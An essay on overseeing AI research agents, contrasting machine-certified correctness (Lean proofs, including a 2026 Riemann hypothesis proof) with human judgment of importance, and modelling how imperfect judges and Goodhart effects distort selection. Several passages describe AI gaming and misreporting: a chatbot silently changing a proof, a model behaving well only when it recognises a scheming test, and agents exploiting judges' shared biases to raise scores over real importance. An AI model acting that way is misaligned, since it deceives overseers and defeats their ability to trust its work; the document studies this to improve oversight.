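# Overseeing AI research when machines can check correctness but people still judge importance

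## What machine checking settles and what it leaves to people

Anyone who oversees research has to decide whether a result is correct and whether it matters. In mathematics, computer programs can now settle whether a proof is correct, even if no person has read it from end to end. People still judge whether a result matters, through peer review, grant panels and the informal opinion of colleagues. This difference has begun to matter because AI systems are doing more of the research. Jan Leike works at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers there wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost all of it.

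A research agent is an AI system that chooses or carries out research tasks over many steps with little human help. Its developers need a standard of good work to train and check it against. Part of that standard can be certified correctness, which means that a machine has checked that a result follows from its stated assumptions. The rest is importance, or how much a correct result matters to a field or to the world, which reviewers also call significance, contribution or impact. Whether human judgment of importance is sound enough to train and supervise research agents against is an open question, and it becomes more pressing as machines get better at checking correctness.

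### How a proof assistant certifies a theorem

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. The user first writes a formal statement, which is code that specifies exactly what the theorem claims, and then writes the proof, also in code. The proof can cite anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean breaks the proof down into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against a fixed set of logical rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof. The check is the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so a reader can believe the theorem without trusting the author.

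The reader still has to trust the kernel. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Lean's developers recommend exporting a proof and running it through several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to all share the same bug. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false statement.

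That machinery had its largest test in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It gives the best possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers can be from its expected value. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, consisting of some 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. A day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted the exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann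 Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the argument from beginning to end. A prose version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. So a proof can now be certified before anyone understands it, and certification no longer takes a lot of human labour. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years by Hales's count, while Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model can verify their own results.

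### The statement that was proved and the statement that was meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line example. The code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and it compiles without errors. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little harm, because the kernel will reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A mistake that made a hard statement easy would be worse, because the kernel would accept a proof of something nobody had asked about.

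The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, since experts had vetted its formal statement long before anyone proved it. Newer or more elaborate mathematics often lacks a vetted statement. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's formal statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would wrongly think the main theorem had been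 checked.

A written proof can also differ from the certified one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true claim about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a faulty proof that swapped the multiplicities of the two roots, and asked for that argument in Lean. The chatbot fixed the error without saying so and returned a valid proof, so the faulty text was now paired with a certificate for a different argument. They then compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with the Lean code released alongside it, and found similar mismatches. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the code needs five. They accept that the code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they object that the code does not certify what the paper says. This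 matters for judging importance as well as correctness, because a reviewer who wants to know what a result contributes will read the paper.

### A correct theorem that nobody needs

A theorem can be correctly stated, correctly proved and accurately described in prose, and still be unimportant. For example, n² + n + 7,412 is even for every natural number n. This is true because n² + n equals n(n + 1), a product of two consecutive numbers, which is always even, and adding an even number keeps it even. Lean would certify this as firmly as it would certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Replacing 7,412 with any other even number gives another theorem that is just as certain, so an agent rewarded only for the number of certified theorems could go on producing them forever.

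A rule against short proofs would not help much. Shortly before Alpöge's release, a different project certified the Riemann hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. That took 66 million lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, nearly four times the length of the proof of the whole hypothesis. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, wrote that the truth of this partial result "was never in doubt" but still found it very impressive as engineering. A certified result can have little value as news about prime numbers and considerable value as a feat of computing, and philosophers disagree about what would make either judgment right.

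Human researchers also prove theorems of doubtful value. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, criticizes papers whose theorems are "really just what the best proof they can find achieves". The effort of finding a proof used to limit the number of such theorems, but it stopped doing so in 2026, when checked results became easy to produce.

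Some critics go further and doubt the worth of certified proofs even of great theorems. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians have traditionally prized intelligible proofs, with ideas that people can grasp, share and build on, and that 17 million lines of code offer none of that yet. "Empty" seems too strong. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only what Alpöge proved now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone follows the argument. But the objection highlights how unusual the case was. Mathematicians had agreed that the hypothesis was important over a century before a machine certified it, whereas there is no such agreement about questions that an agent picks for itself.

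### Where certification runs out

Mathematics is the strongest case for machine checking, and code comes close behind. Tests can show whether a program gives the required outputs, and for some programs, such as con-leche, a formal proof covers every possible input. But a program may pass all its tests and still be one its users would rather not maintain. For such cases, *benchmarking real work*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes asking a software project's maintainers whether they would merge an AI's contribution, which again relies on human judgment.

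In experimental science, machine checking covers only part of the work. A machine can confirm that the analysis code runs properly and the averages are right even when the experiment does not support the conclusion. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI safety. An agent builds a test of whether a model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model may see the filename and behave well during the test. Every number from the test could then be correct without supporting the conclusion that the model does not scheme.

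Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks describes the boundary between what machine checking settles and what it leaves to people. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether they have been met. A fuzzy task, such as saying what a paper implies, lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the result. The two are ends of a spectrum, and crisp work tends to involve fuzzy decisions, such as which behaviours a safety test should look for.

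Bowkis and colleagues add that a fuzzy task may still be easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus without being able to say how. The researchers worry about tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Judging importance is clearly fuzzy, but evidence is needed to establish how far people's judgments of it are also systematically flawed. The answer matters a lot, since Leike thinks automated research may end up held back by fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste, the ability to judge which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing.

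### Three jobs for a judge of importance

Oversight uses the same human judgment in several ways, and its use as a training signal has the deepest effect. People score or compare an agent's outputs, and developers adjust the agent to produce more of what scored well. Because human scores are slow and expensive to collect, developers often use them to train a reward model, which predicts human approval and can score millions of outputs. Training can therefore turn a quirk in the judges' taste into a lasting tendency that affects everything the agent does afterwards.

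People also use judgment to filter finished work, deciding what to publish, build on or act on. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers in a late stage of automation to resemble a funding body that evaluates what its grants have produced. Mistakes in filtering spread less than mistakes in a training signal, at least until later work builds on them.

Steering, the choice of what to work on next, has to happen before there is any result to check, so a proof assistant can't help with it. Researchers at Anthropic built TASTE, a benchmark of experienced safety researchers' preferences between research proposals, and write that for the hardest-to-verify tasks "we have to use human judgment as ground truth". Steering errors are also the hardest to notice, because a good project that nobody started leaves no work for later readers to examine, unlike a bad paper that passes a filter.

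In each of these jobs, the judgment is an oversight target, meaning a judgment or score that people use to train an AI system or to select or approve its work. A sound target has to pass four tests.

### Reliability, and two ways to measure it

Reliability is the extent to which different judges, or one judge on two occasions, give the same work the same score. Judges can differ in overall severity, called level noise, as when one scores everything a point lower than another. They can also differ in which qualities they reward, called pattern noise, as when one prefers bold proposals and another prefers careful ones. Pattern noise does more damage because it changes the ranking.

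The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that is common to all judges. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the variation:

intraclass correlation = variance between works ÷ (variance between works + level noise + pattern noise)

Suppose scores on a ten-point scale have a total variance of 4. Differences between the works that all judges agree on account for 1, differences in the judges' severity (level noise) for another 1, and differences in taste, passing moods and slips for the remaining 2. The intraclass correlation is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. If the same judges score every work, a harsh judge lowers all the scores equally without changing the ranking, so some studies leave out level noise. The same data then give 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. Two published figures may therefore differ only because the studies used different versions of the correlation.

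For yes-or-no decisions researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each accept 20 of the same 100 papers, with 8 in common, they both reject 68 and so agree on 76. Two reviewers who each accepted 20 at random would both accept about 4 and both reject about 64, so they would agree on about 68. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. When reviewers reject most papers, a high percentage of agreement may reflect little more than their shared tendency to reject.

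### Validity, stability and resistance to optimisation

Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, and agreement among judges is not enough to establish it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. A panel of them would have scored highly for reliability on the question, but they were wrong. An error that most judges make in the same direction is a shared bias. Averaging judges' scores reduces noise but leaves shared bias unchanged. In the example above, taking the mean of nine independent judges per work would raise the common share of the variance from 0.25 to 0.75 without removing any bias the judges share.

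Stability is how little a judgment changes over time and under the influence of the system being judged. A field's opinion of a result may change over ten years, for good or bad reasons. A reviewer's opinion may change within minutes if the agent that did the work also writes the argument for its importance.

The remaining test is whether a judge stays reliable under optimisation pressure, which is how hard someone searches or trains for outputs that raise the judge's score. A judge may do well on ordinary papers and badly under such pressure. For example, reviewers may treat clear writing as a sign of careful thought, and among human authors the two do tend to go together. An agent trained on those reviewers' scores can learn to write clearly without thinking carefully, and clear writing then no longer indicates careful thought in the papers the reviewers have to judge. Bowkis and colleagues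 expect that training on human approval will similarly remove the mistakes that reviewers catch, leaving mostly those they are least likely to see.

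## What a judgment of importance could be right about

A judge's scores are valid if they track importance, so testing them requires some idea of what importance is. Mathematicians hold at least three views of it, and each would lead to a different way of overseeing research agents. On the community view, importance is whatever people collectively judge it to be. On the consequence view, importance is a fact about what a result explains, unifies or makes possible, and people can be wrong about it. On the understanding view, research exists to improve human understanding, so a proof that nobody can explain has little value.

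### The community view

Mark Braverman of Princeton University defends the community view in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). All true theorems have the same logical standing, and most have no direct practical use, so Braverman concludes that their significance comes from the value people assign to them. Mathematicians used to leave much of this judgment to a familiar standard, by which a result mattered if it advanced an established goal or overcame a notoriously hard obstacle. Now that machines can overcome such obstacles on demand, Braverman wants mathematicians to openly take responsibility for deciding which questions are worth pursuing. In Braverman's view, AI can help them explore and evaluate, but it can't decide what matters to them, because humans are "the ultimate reference point".

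If this is right, a panel that fairly represents the community has no problem of validity. Overseers would have to check that they had asked the right people and recorded the answers accurately, as election officials do, but there would be no further fact about importance for the panel to get wrong.

Braverman compares proofs to gold. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed the same day, nobody would accuse the appraisers of unfairly changing their standards. The analogy supports only part of the view, though. Alchemy would lower the price of gold without changing how well gold conducts electricity. Similarly, making proofs easy to produce can change how much credit a proof deserves without changing what follows from the theorem. A community clearly has authority over credit, but its authority over the rest is less clear.

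The view also has to specify which community. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes mathematicians who want formal proofs to play a greater part in research and teaching, and others who want the opposite. Neighbouring fields may also value different parts of the same subject. In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, Venkatesh gives the example of the QR algorithm, which computes eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. Numerical analysts consider it fundamental, and Venkatesh, a pure mathematician who won a Fields Medal, thinks it is also a remarkable piece of pure mathematics. Yet few of the pure mathematicians Venkatesh asked had heard of it. Nor did pure mathematicians discover it, and their way of setting up linear algebra makes it hard to think of.

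Judgments of importance also depend on when they are made. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved a problem of Gauss's in number theory. Mathematicians disregarded the proof until after Heegner's death, and recognised it as essentially valid only once others had proved the same result. Venkatesh attributes this to imprecisions in an older work that Heegner relied on, to Heegner's status as an outsider, and perhaps to an explicit style that had gone out of fashion. A proof assistant could have resolved the doubts about correctness, but not any prejudice against the style. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that the interests of a healthy field keep evolving, so predicting what some fixed group would find interesting does not reproduce the process that has guided mathematics. An agent trained on the judgments of a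 2026 panel would tend to keep that panel's taste even as the field's interests changed.

A community's stated values can also differ from what it rewards. In *Only Anatevka*, Sussman (2026) discusses a petition warning that mathematicians who are proving the same results as an AI system "may be forced to abruptly abort" their projects, whatever insights those might bring. Sussman asks who would force them. If the field rewarded understanding as much as it claims to, someone with a more illuminating proof would have good reason to continue. An agent trained on past hiring and publishing decisions would learn what the field rewarded, which may not be what its members say they care about.

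The hardest case for the community view is one where the system under review shapes the community's judgment. If the community's opinion is the standard, an agent can make its work important by persuading mathematicians that it is. Braverman adds that a community is a credible reference point only if plenty of its members are actively doing the work. This helps a little, but an agent can also change the minds of active mathematicians, whether by proving something surprising, as a colleague might, or by writing a flattering summary. Any rule that accepts the first influence and excludes the second has to separate good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones, and that brings back a standard that the community can fail to meet.

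### The consequence view

John von Neumann gave a reason to want such a standard. In a 1947 essay quoted in Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), he warned that a field far from its empirical sources may become "a disorganized mass of details and complexities". Contact with more empirical subjects can prevent this, as can people with exceptionally good taste. If the members of such a field were content, it would be hard to explain on the community view what was wrong with it. The consequence view provides an easy explanation, which is that the field would have stopped producing anything that helps elsewhere.

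Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, suggested a test of this kind, which is whether an established theorem in one area turns out to be exactly the tool needed in another. He called this almost the only sure sign that a research direction was worthwhile, though he accepted that some worthwhile directions never produce such a theorem. The mathematician Terence Tao took a similar position in a 2024 interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*. He suspects that objectively good mathematics exists and that mathematicians' different value systems are different ways of reaching it. His example is curved space, which geometers studied purely as theory before physicists needed it for general relativity.

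If the importance of research depends on its consequences, it can take decades to become clear. Bernhard Riemann set out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein used it in general relativity, which he completed in 1915. Nobody deciding whether to support Riemann's work could have waited 61 years, and someone choosing an agent's next task has much less time. Judging research by its consequences is therefore usable for oversight only if people or machines can recognise early signs of later importance.

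In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) looked for such signs in Mathlib. Its contributors mark the main results of each file, maintain lists of notable theorems, and refer to some theorems by name. Gangloff fitted a statistical model to predict these choices from features available as soon as a theorem has a proof, such as the length of the statement and the proof and the depth of the chain of results beneath it. In pairs of theorems from the same subfield, where mathematicians had singled out only one, the model ranked that one higher 78% to 83% of the time. Adding data on how often later proofs used each theorem did not improve the predictions.

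This is encouraging for early judgment, but Gangloff was mostly predicting what mathematicians single out, which may not be what has the largest consequences. Ranking the pairs by later use alone was correct only 58% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mathematicians' taste may track something other than usefulness, or counting uses may be a poor measure of consequences, since a dull technical lemma can appear in thousands of proofs.

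Definitions were much harder to judge early. The same kinds of features ranked 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% for later use and only 55% for a language model's ratings. A good new concept may therefore be an agent's most valuable contribution and also the hardest to judge early. Gangloff suggests that an exploring agent could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use.

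### The understanding view

In the 1993 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston argues that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that theorems are a means to it. Even if one person could prove every theorem a field was heading toward, "they are wasted if nobody else learns them". As a young mathematician, Thurston proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and advising others not to enter it. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but the papers were hard to learn from, and newcomers wanted to understand the subject and prove theorems of their own. These correct and significant results therefore left fewer people who understood the subject. Research agents could have the same effect on many fields at once.

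David Bessis, who left mathematical research to found a machine-learning startup, applies Thurston's view to AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis describes a theorem that was easy to state and prove once the right definitions had been found, which was the hard part. The definitions later appeared in a 700-page book, and one of them helped Bessis settle a classical conjecture. Only the conjecture raised Bessis's standing, because by the field's unwritten rules "definitions are worth zero points". The essay, published in April, also imagined an AI lab producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. Bessis returned to that passage in *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026), three days after Alpöge's release. The real proof had taken seven months to arrive and was more than eight times as long as the imagined one.

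De Toffoli and Duede also argue that someone who works through an intelligible proof has a reason to believe the theorem that does not rest on anyone's word. Running Lean on an unreadable proof shows that the theorem is true, but not why.

Opaque results are a problem for the strict version of this view. Patients benefited from general anaesthetics for well over a century while doctors had no good account of how they work. Theorems that rest on the Riemann hypothesis would gain in the same way from a proof of it that nobody understood. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) expects mathematicians to come to use verified but partly opaque results as instruments. Understanding is surely a large part of what makes research valuable, but these cases suggest that it isn't all of it. Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*,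 argues more modestly that people often need to understand knowledge before they can use it, which would make understanding valuable partly for its consequences.

It also matters whose understanding counts. Thurston found that topologists could grasp parts of one proof in two minutes while analysts needed an hour's lecture, and that the reverse was true of other parts. Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, replied that understanding has many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about extrapolating to the needs of others.

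An advantage of the understanding view for oversight is that people can test for understanding soon after a result appears. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) compares two pieces of work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked with Alpöge and machine assistance, explained the main ideas of their proof to Tao in a half-hour phone call. OpenAI's proof came as 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly said they had read it all. Gamburd points out that nothing in the training of such systems favours a legible proof over an illegible one, because the reward comes from the proof checker. Developers could add a reward for explanation, but they shouldn't rely on readers saying they understand, since people can feel they follow an argument when they don't. Asking readers to use the idea on a new problem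 would be a better test.

### Whether a good prover needs good taste

All three views leave room for people to supply the judgment while machines supply the proofs. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, doubts that the two jobs can be separated. In a talk at the Fields Institute, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, he responded to an earlier essay by Venkatesh about an imagined machine, Alephzero, that teaches itself mathematics from school level to graduate textbooks and is released the next morning. Gowers argued that a program unable to tell interesting statements from boring ones would be extremely limited in what it could prove. He was disagreeing with a common expectation that computers would become good at proving statements but, lacking any aesthetic sense, would need humans to tell them what to prove. He also argued, as Venkatesh had, that how interesting a statement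 is depends partly on objective features of how it fits into existing mathematics, so machines could learn to judge it.

The size of the search makes the first claim plausible. If a prover has ten options at each of thirty steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. The prover has to pick intermediate results that are likely to help, which means judging which statements are worth proving.

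The AI proofs of 2026 partly support Gowers. Systems that proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved the Navier–Stokes problem must have been good at choosing intermediate steps. But scale may have made up for some lack of taste. By Gamburd's account, about ten thousand agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent if all of them ran throughout. Gowers observed in August 2026 that AI's successes so far were mostly counterexamples, which the systems found by drawing on wide knowledge and exploring many paths that humans would have thought unpromising.

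Knowing which lemma will help with a given target is also different from knowing which targets are worth pursuing. People set the most famous targets of 2026 long before that year, and Gangloff notes that models still work towards fixed objectives within an existing framework. Gangloff also had a language model write dull variants of notable theorems and asked a model to pick out the original. It succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 26% for random choice. The models in that study, from 2024, are far weaker than the ones behind the 2026 proofs, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems can do.

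Even a prover with good taste might not share human taste. Venkatesh compares his own solution to a problem about whole numbers a and b with one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. Venkatesh usually works with remainders after division by a prime number, because they obey most of the rules of school algebra and are easy to think about. AlphaProof went straight to remainders after division by ab + 1, which usually isn't prime. It didn't need the convenience that makes primes attractive to people. Alpöge's proof might likewise contain many lemmas that are useful to a machine but don't interest mathematicians.

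Current provers were also trained on human mathematics, so any taste they share with people may be inherited. Gamburd describes a test by the number theorist Peter Sarnak that would remove this influence. A prover would be given no outside data or theory and asked to prove or disprove a conjecture whose known proof depends on a large body of abstract ideas. Sarnak predicts that it will fail. If a prover passed by developing concepts that mathematicians recognised, that would be good evidence that mathematical interest depends on objective features of mathematics. For now, an agent's taste is useful as a second opinion, but its agreement with human judges is weak evidence that either is right.

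### Interest as compression

Bengio and Malkin (2024) propose one candidate for such an objective feature in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*. They suggest that a good library of theorems is a compressed version of everything provable, so it should be short, and many provable statements should lie within a few steps of it. A new theorem is useful to the extent that it brings more statements within k steps, relative to the length it adds. They want a training objective that needs no human labels of interest, although they think pre-training on theorems that people like is probably a good idea.

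This deals with the infinitely many theorems stating that n² + n plus some even number, such as 7,412, is even. If the library contains "n² + n is even" and "the sum of two even numbers is even", each of these theorems can be proved in a step or two. Adding them separately would make the library longer and shorten almost no other proofs, so the agent would gain nothing.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, tested the related idea that mathematicians keep their work short by building definitions on other definitions, much as place notation writes a million in seven digits instead of a million tally marks. In Mathlib, as definitions became more deeply nested, the length of an entry with every reference fully expanded grew exponentially, while its length as written stayed about the same. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence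 and the Structure of Mathematics*, think machines will need such shortcuts too, because even an agent a billion times faster than people could not handle proofs of astronomical length. That would give humans and machines a reason to value some of the same concepts.

Still, the evidence shows that the mathematics people chose to keep compresses well, which does not mean that people would care about any theorem that compresses well. In Gangloff's data, the ratio of proof length to statement length, a simple measure of compression, ranked 67% to 69% of pairs correctly, far fewer than the full set of features did. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes a stenographer who shortens Tycho Brahe's astronomical catalogue by copying it in shorthand, which requires no understanding of the planets.

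Bengio and Whitammer also acknowledge that computing their objective directly would take too much computation. There are infinitely many provable statements, most of them dull, so any practical version needs weights that set which ones count and by how much. If people choose those weights, the objective again depends on human judgment of importance.

### What disagreement between judges would mean

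Suppose half the judges on a panel give one project 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3, while everyone gives a second project 6. Both projects average 6. On the consequence view, each project has a true importance that the judges estimate with error, so averaging their scores is right, and the spread shows only that the estimate for the first project is less certain. On the community view, it may be that half the community values the first project highly and the other half doesn't, with nobody mistaken, and an agent trained on the average would never learn about this disagreement. The understanding view allows both readings, since a result might teach topologists a lot and analysts little, but a judge can also misjudge what others will learn from it.

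Gangloff's data suggest that mathematicians share many of their standards for which theorems stand out. A single set of weights on the features kept 91% to 99% of the model's predictive power for each of the three ways of singling out theorems, and giving each subfield its own weights did not help. Individual authors had small but stable preferences of their own. However, Gangloff compared theorems only within a subfield or a paper. Mathematicians might agree about which theorems in algebra stand out but disagree about whether algebra deserves more attention than probability, a question closer to the choice that someone steering a research agent has to make. Gangloff also cautions that agreement within one culture may only reflect what its members have learned to value together.

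Overseers can identify some of the error by having each judge score the same work twice, far enough apart that the judge has forgotten the first score. If the two scores differ and nothing relevant has changed, the difference is error on any of the three views. If two judges disagree in the same way both times, one of them may have a stable bias, or they may legitimately value different things. Averaging their scores would reduce the effect of a bias, but it would also hide a legitimate difference in values.

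## The mathematics of selecting research by an imperfect judge

How much averaging helps depends on how much of their error the judges have in common. A small statistical model makes this precise. It takes the consequence view of importance and splits a judge's score into three parts:

score = true importance + shared bias + noise

Shared bias here includes only errors that differ between proposals, such as overrating those on a fashionable topic, because overrating every proposal equally would not change the ranking. Noise is the error peculiar to each judge, including level noise if different judges score different proposals. To keep the mathematics simple, we assume that each part follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and is independent of the others.

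### The best of a hundred proposals

Suppose a research agent writes n proposals and a judge picks the one with the highest score. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest will be, on average, m standard deviations above the mean. The value of m grows with n, but more and more slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 for 100 draws, about 3.85 for 10,000 and 6.45 for ten billion.

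Only part of that lead is importance. Let ρ be the correlation between score and importance. Under the bell-curve assumption, a proposal that scores s standard deviations above the mean is on average ρ × s standard deviations above the mean in importance. Putting m in place of s gives

expected importance of the winner = ρ × m

in standard deviations of true importance above the average proposal. A perfect judge has a ρ of 1 and gets the full 2.51. A judge who scores at random has a ρ of 0 and gains nothing.

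Agreement between judges helps to estimate ρ. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34 for journal peer review, so 34% of the variance in a judge's scores comes from whatever the judges share and 66% is noise. If importance is all they share, ρ is the square root of 0.34, or 0.58, and one judge's pick has an expected importance of 1.46. Averaging three judges cuts the noise from 0.66 to 0.22 and leaves the shared part at 0.34. Importance then makes up 0.34 ÷ 0.56 of the variance, which raises ρ to 0.78 and the expected importance to 1.95. With an unlimited number of judges, the noise averages out and the expected importance reaches 2.51.

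Now suppose that half of the variance the judges share comes from bias. They agree as much as before, but importance accounts for only 0.17 of the variance in one judge's scores. The table gives the expected importance of the highest-scoring of 100 proposals in each case.

| Number of judges | Judges share only importance | Half of what judges share is bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.38 |
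| Unlimited | 2.51 | 1.77 |

Averaging doesn't remove the shared bias, so three judges without the bias choose better than any number of judges with it. Searching harder still helps in this model. If the agent wrote 10,000 proposals instead of 100, a single judge's pick would improve from 1.46 to about 2.2 without the bias, and from 1.03 to about 1.6 with it. This result may not hold under more realistic assumptions.

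### Why agreement cannot reveal the bias

Both columns of the table assume the same agreement of 0.34 between judges, so that figure can't show which column applies. Checking the winner with a second judge wouldn't help either. Suppose scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The top-scoring of 100 proposals then gets about 75 from the first judge. A second judge who scores it independently would give it about 58.5 on average, because only 34% of the 25-point lead carries over. If the judges agree only because both respond to importance, 58.5 is the right score. If half of what they share is bias, the proposal deserves only about 54, and the second judge has repeated part of the first one's mistake. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence from outside the panel, such as what the work later led to.

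The drop from 75 to 58.5 would happen even if nobody had tried to influence the judge. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example by Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed.

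### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. The optimizer's curse is an example of what they call regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. They write that it "cannot be avoided", since no measure is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to correct for, because Bayes' theorem shows how much to discount a high score.

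These claims are compatible. Discounting corrects an overseer's expectations, and it can improve the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one proposal has a 70 from a single judge and another has an average of 62 from nine judges. If agreement between judges is 0.34 and they share no bias, the discounted scores are about 57 and 60, so the second proposal is the better bet. But discounting can't recover the importance lost by picking the wrong proposal, and the right discount depends on the shared bias. If half of what the judges share is bias, each proposal's discounted lead over the average proposal should be halved again.

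In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a range where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, when an agent can run a thousand experiments with little effort, a long list of experiments may be little evidence of thorough work. Causal Goodhart comes from acting on something that merely accompanies the goal. Important results tend to lead to many seminar invitations, but presenting a dull result at ten seminars doesn't make it important.

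Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent knows how a regulator will choose and selects the options beforehand, favouring those where the agent's goal and the regulator's error are both high. For example, an agent that prefers projects needing a lot of computing power could write up those projects in the style that judges overrate and describe the rest plainly. The judges would then tend to pick compute-heavy projects without having decided to favour them.

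An agent may not aim for a high score until someone rewards it for one. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Training an agent on judges' scores creates the same kind of incentive.

### When an agent can search for what judges overrate

In the simple model, the agent submits finished proposals whose importance and bias are fixed. An agent trained on scores can change the two separately, for example by writing ten introductions to the same result or choosing topics according to how judges usually react to them. It can learn to exploit shared bias much more easily than noise, because shared bias shows up in everyone's scores, while the agent usually doesn't know which judge it will get or what mood that judge will be in. A reward model trained on ratings from many judges also averages out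 much of their noise but keeps their shared bias, as a very large panel would.

A small calculation shows how much effort this can divert. Let appeal be whatever raises scores without raising importance, and suppose a point of appeal raises the score as much as a point of importance. Suppose also that x points of importance take 9x² units of effort and y points of appeal take y², so each further point takes more effort than the last. An agent with a fixed amount of effort gets the highest score when a little more of either would take the same extra effort. That extra effort is proportional to 9x for importance and to y for appeal, so the agent should produce nine times as much appeal as importance (y = 9x).

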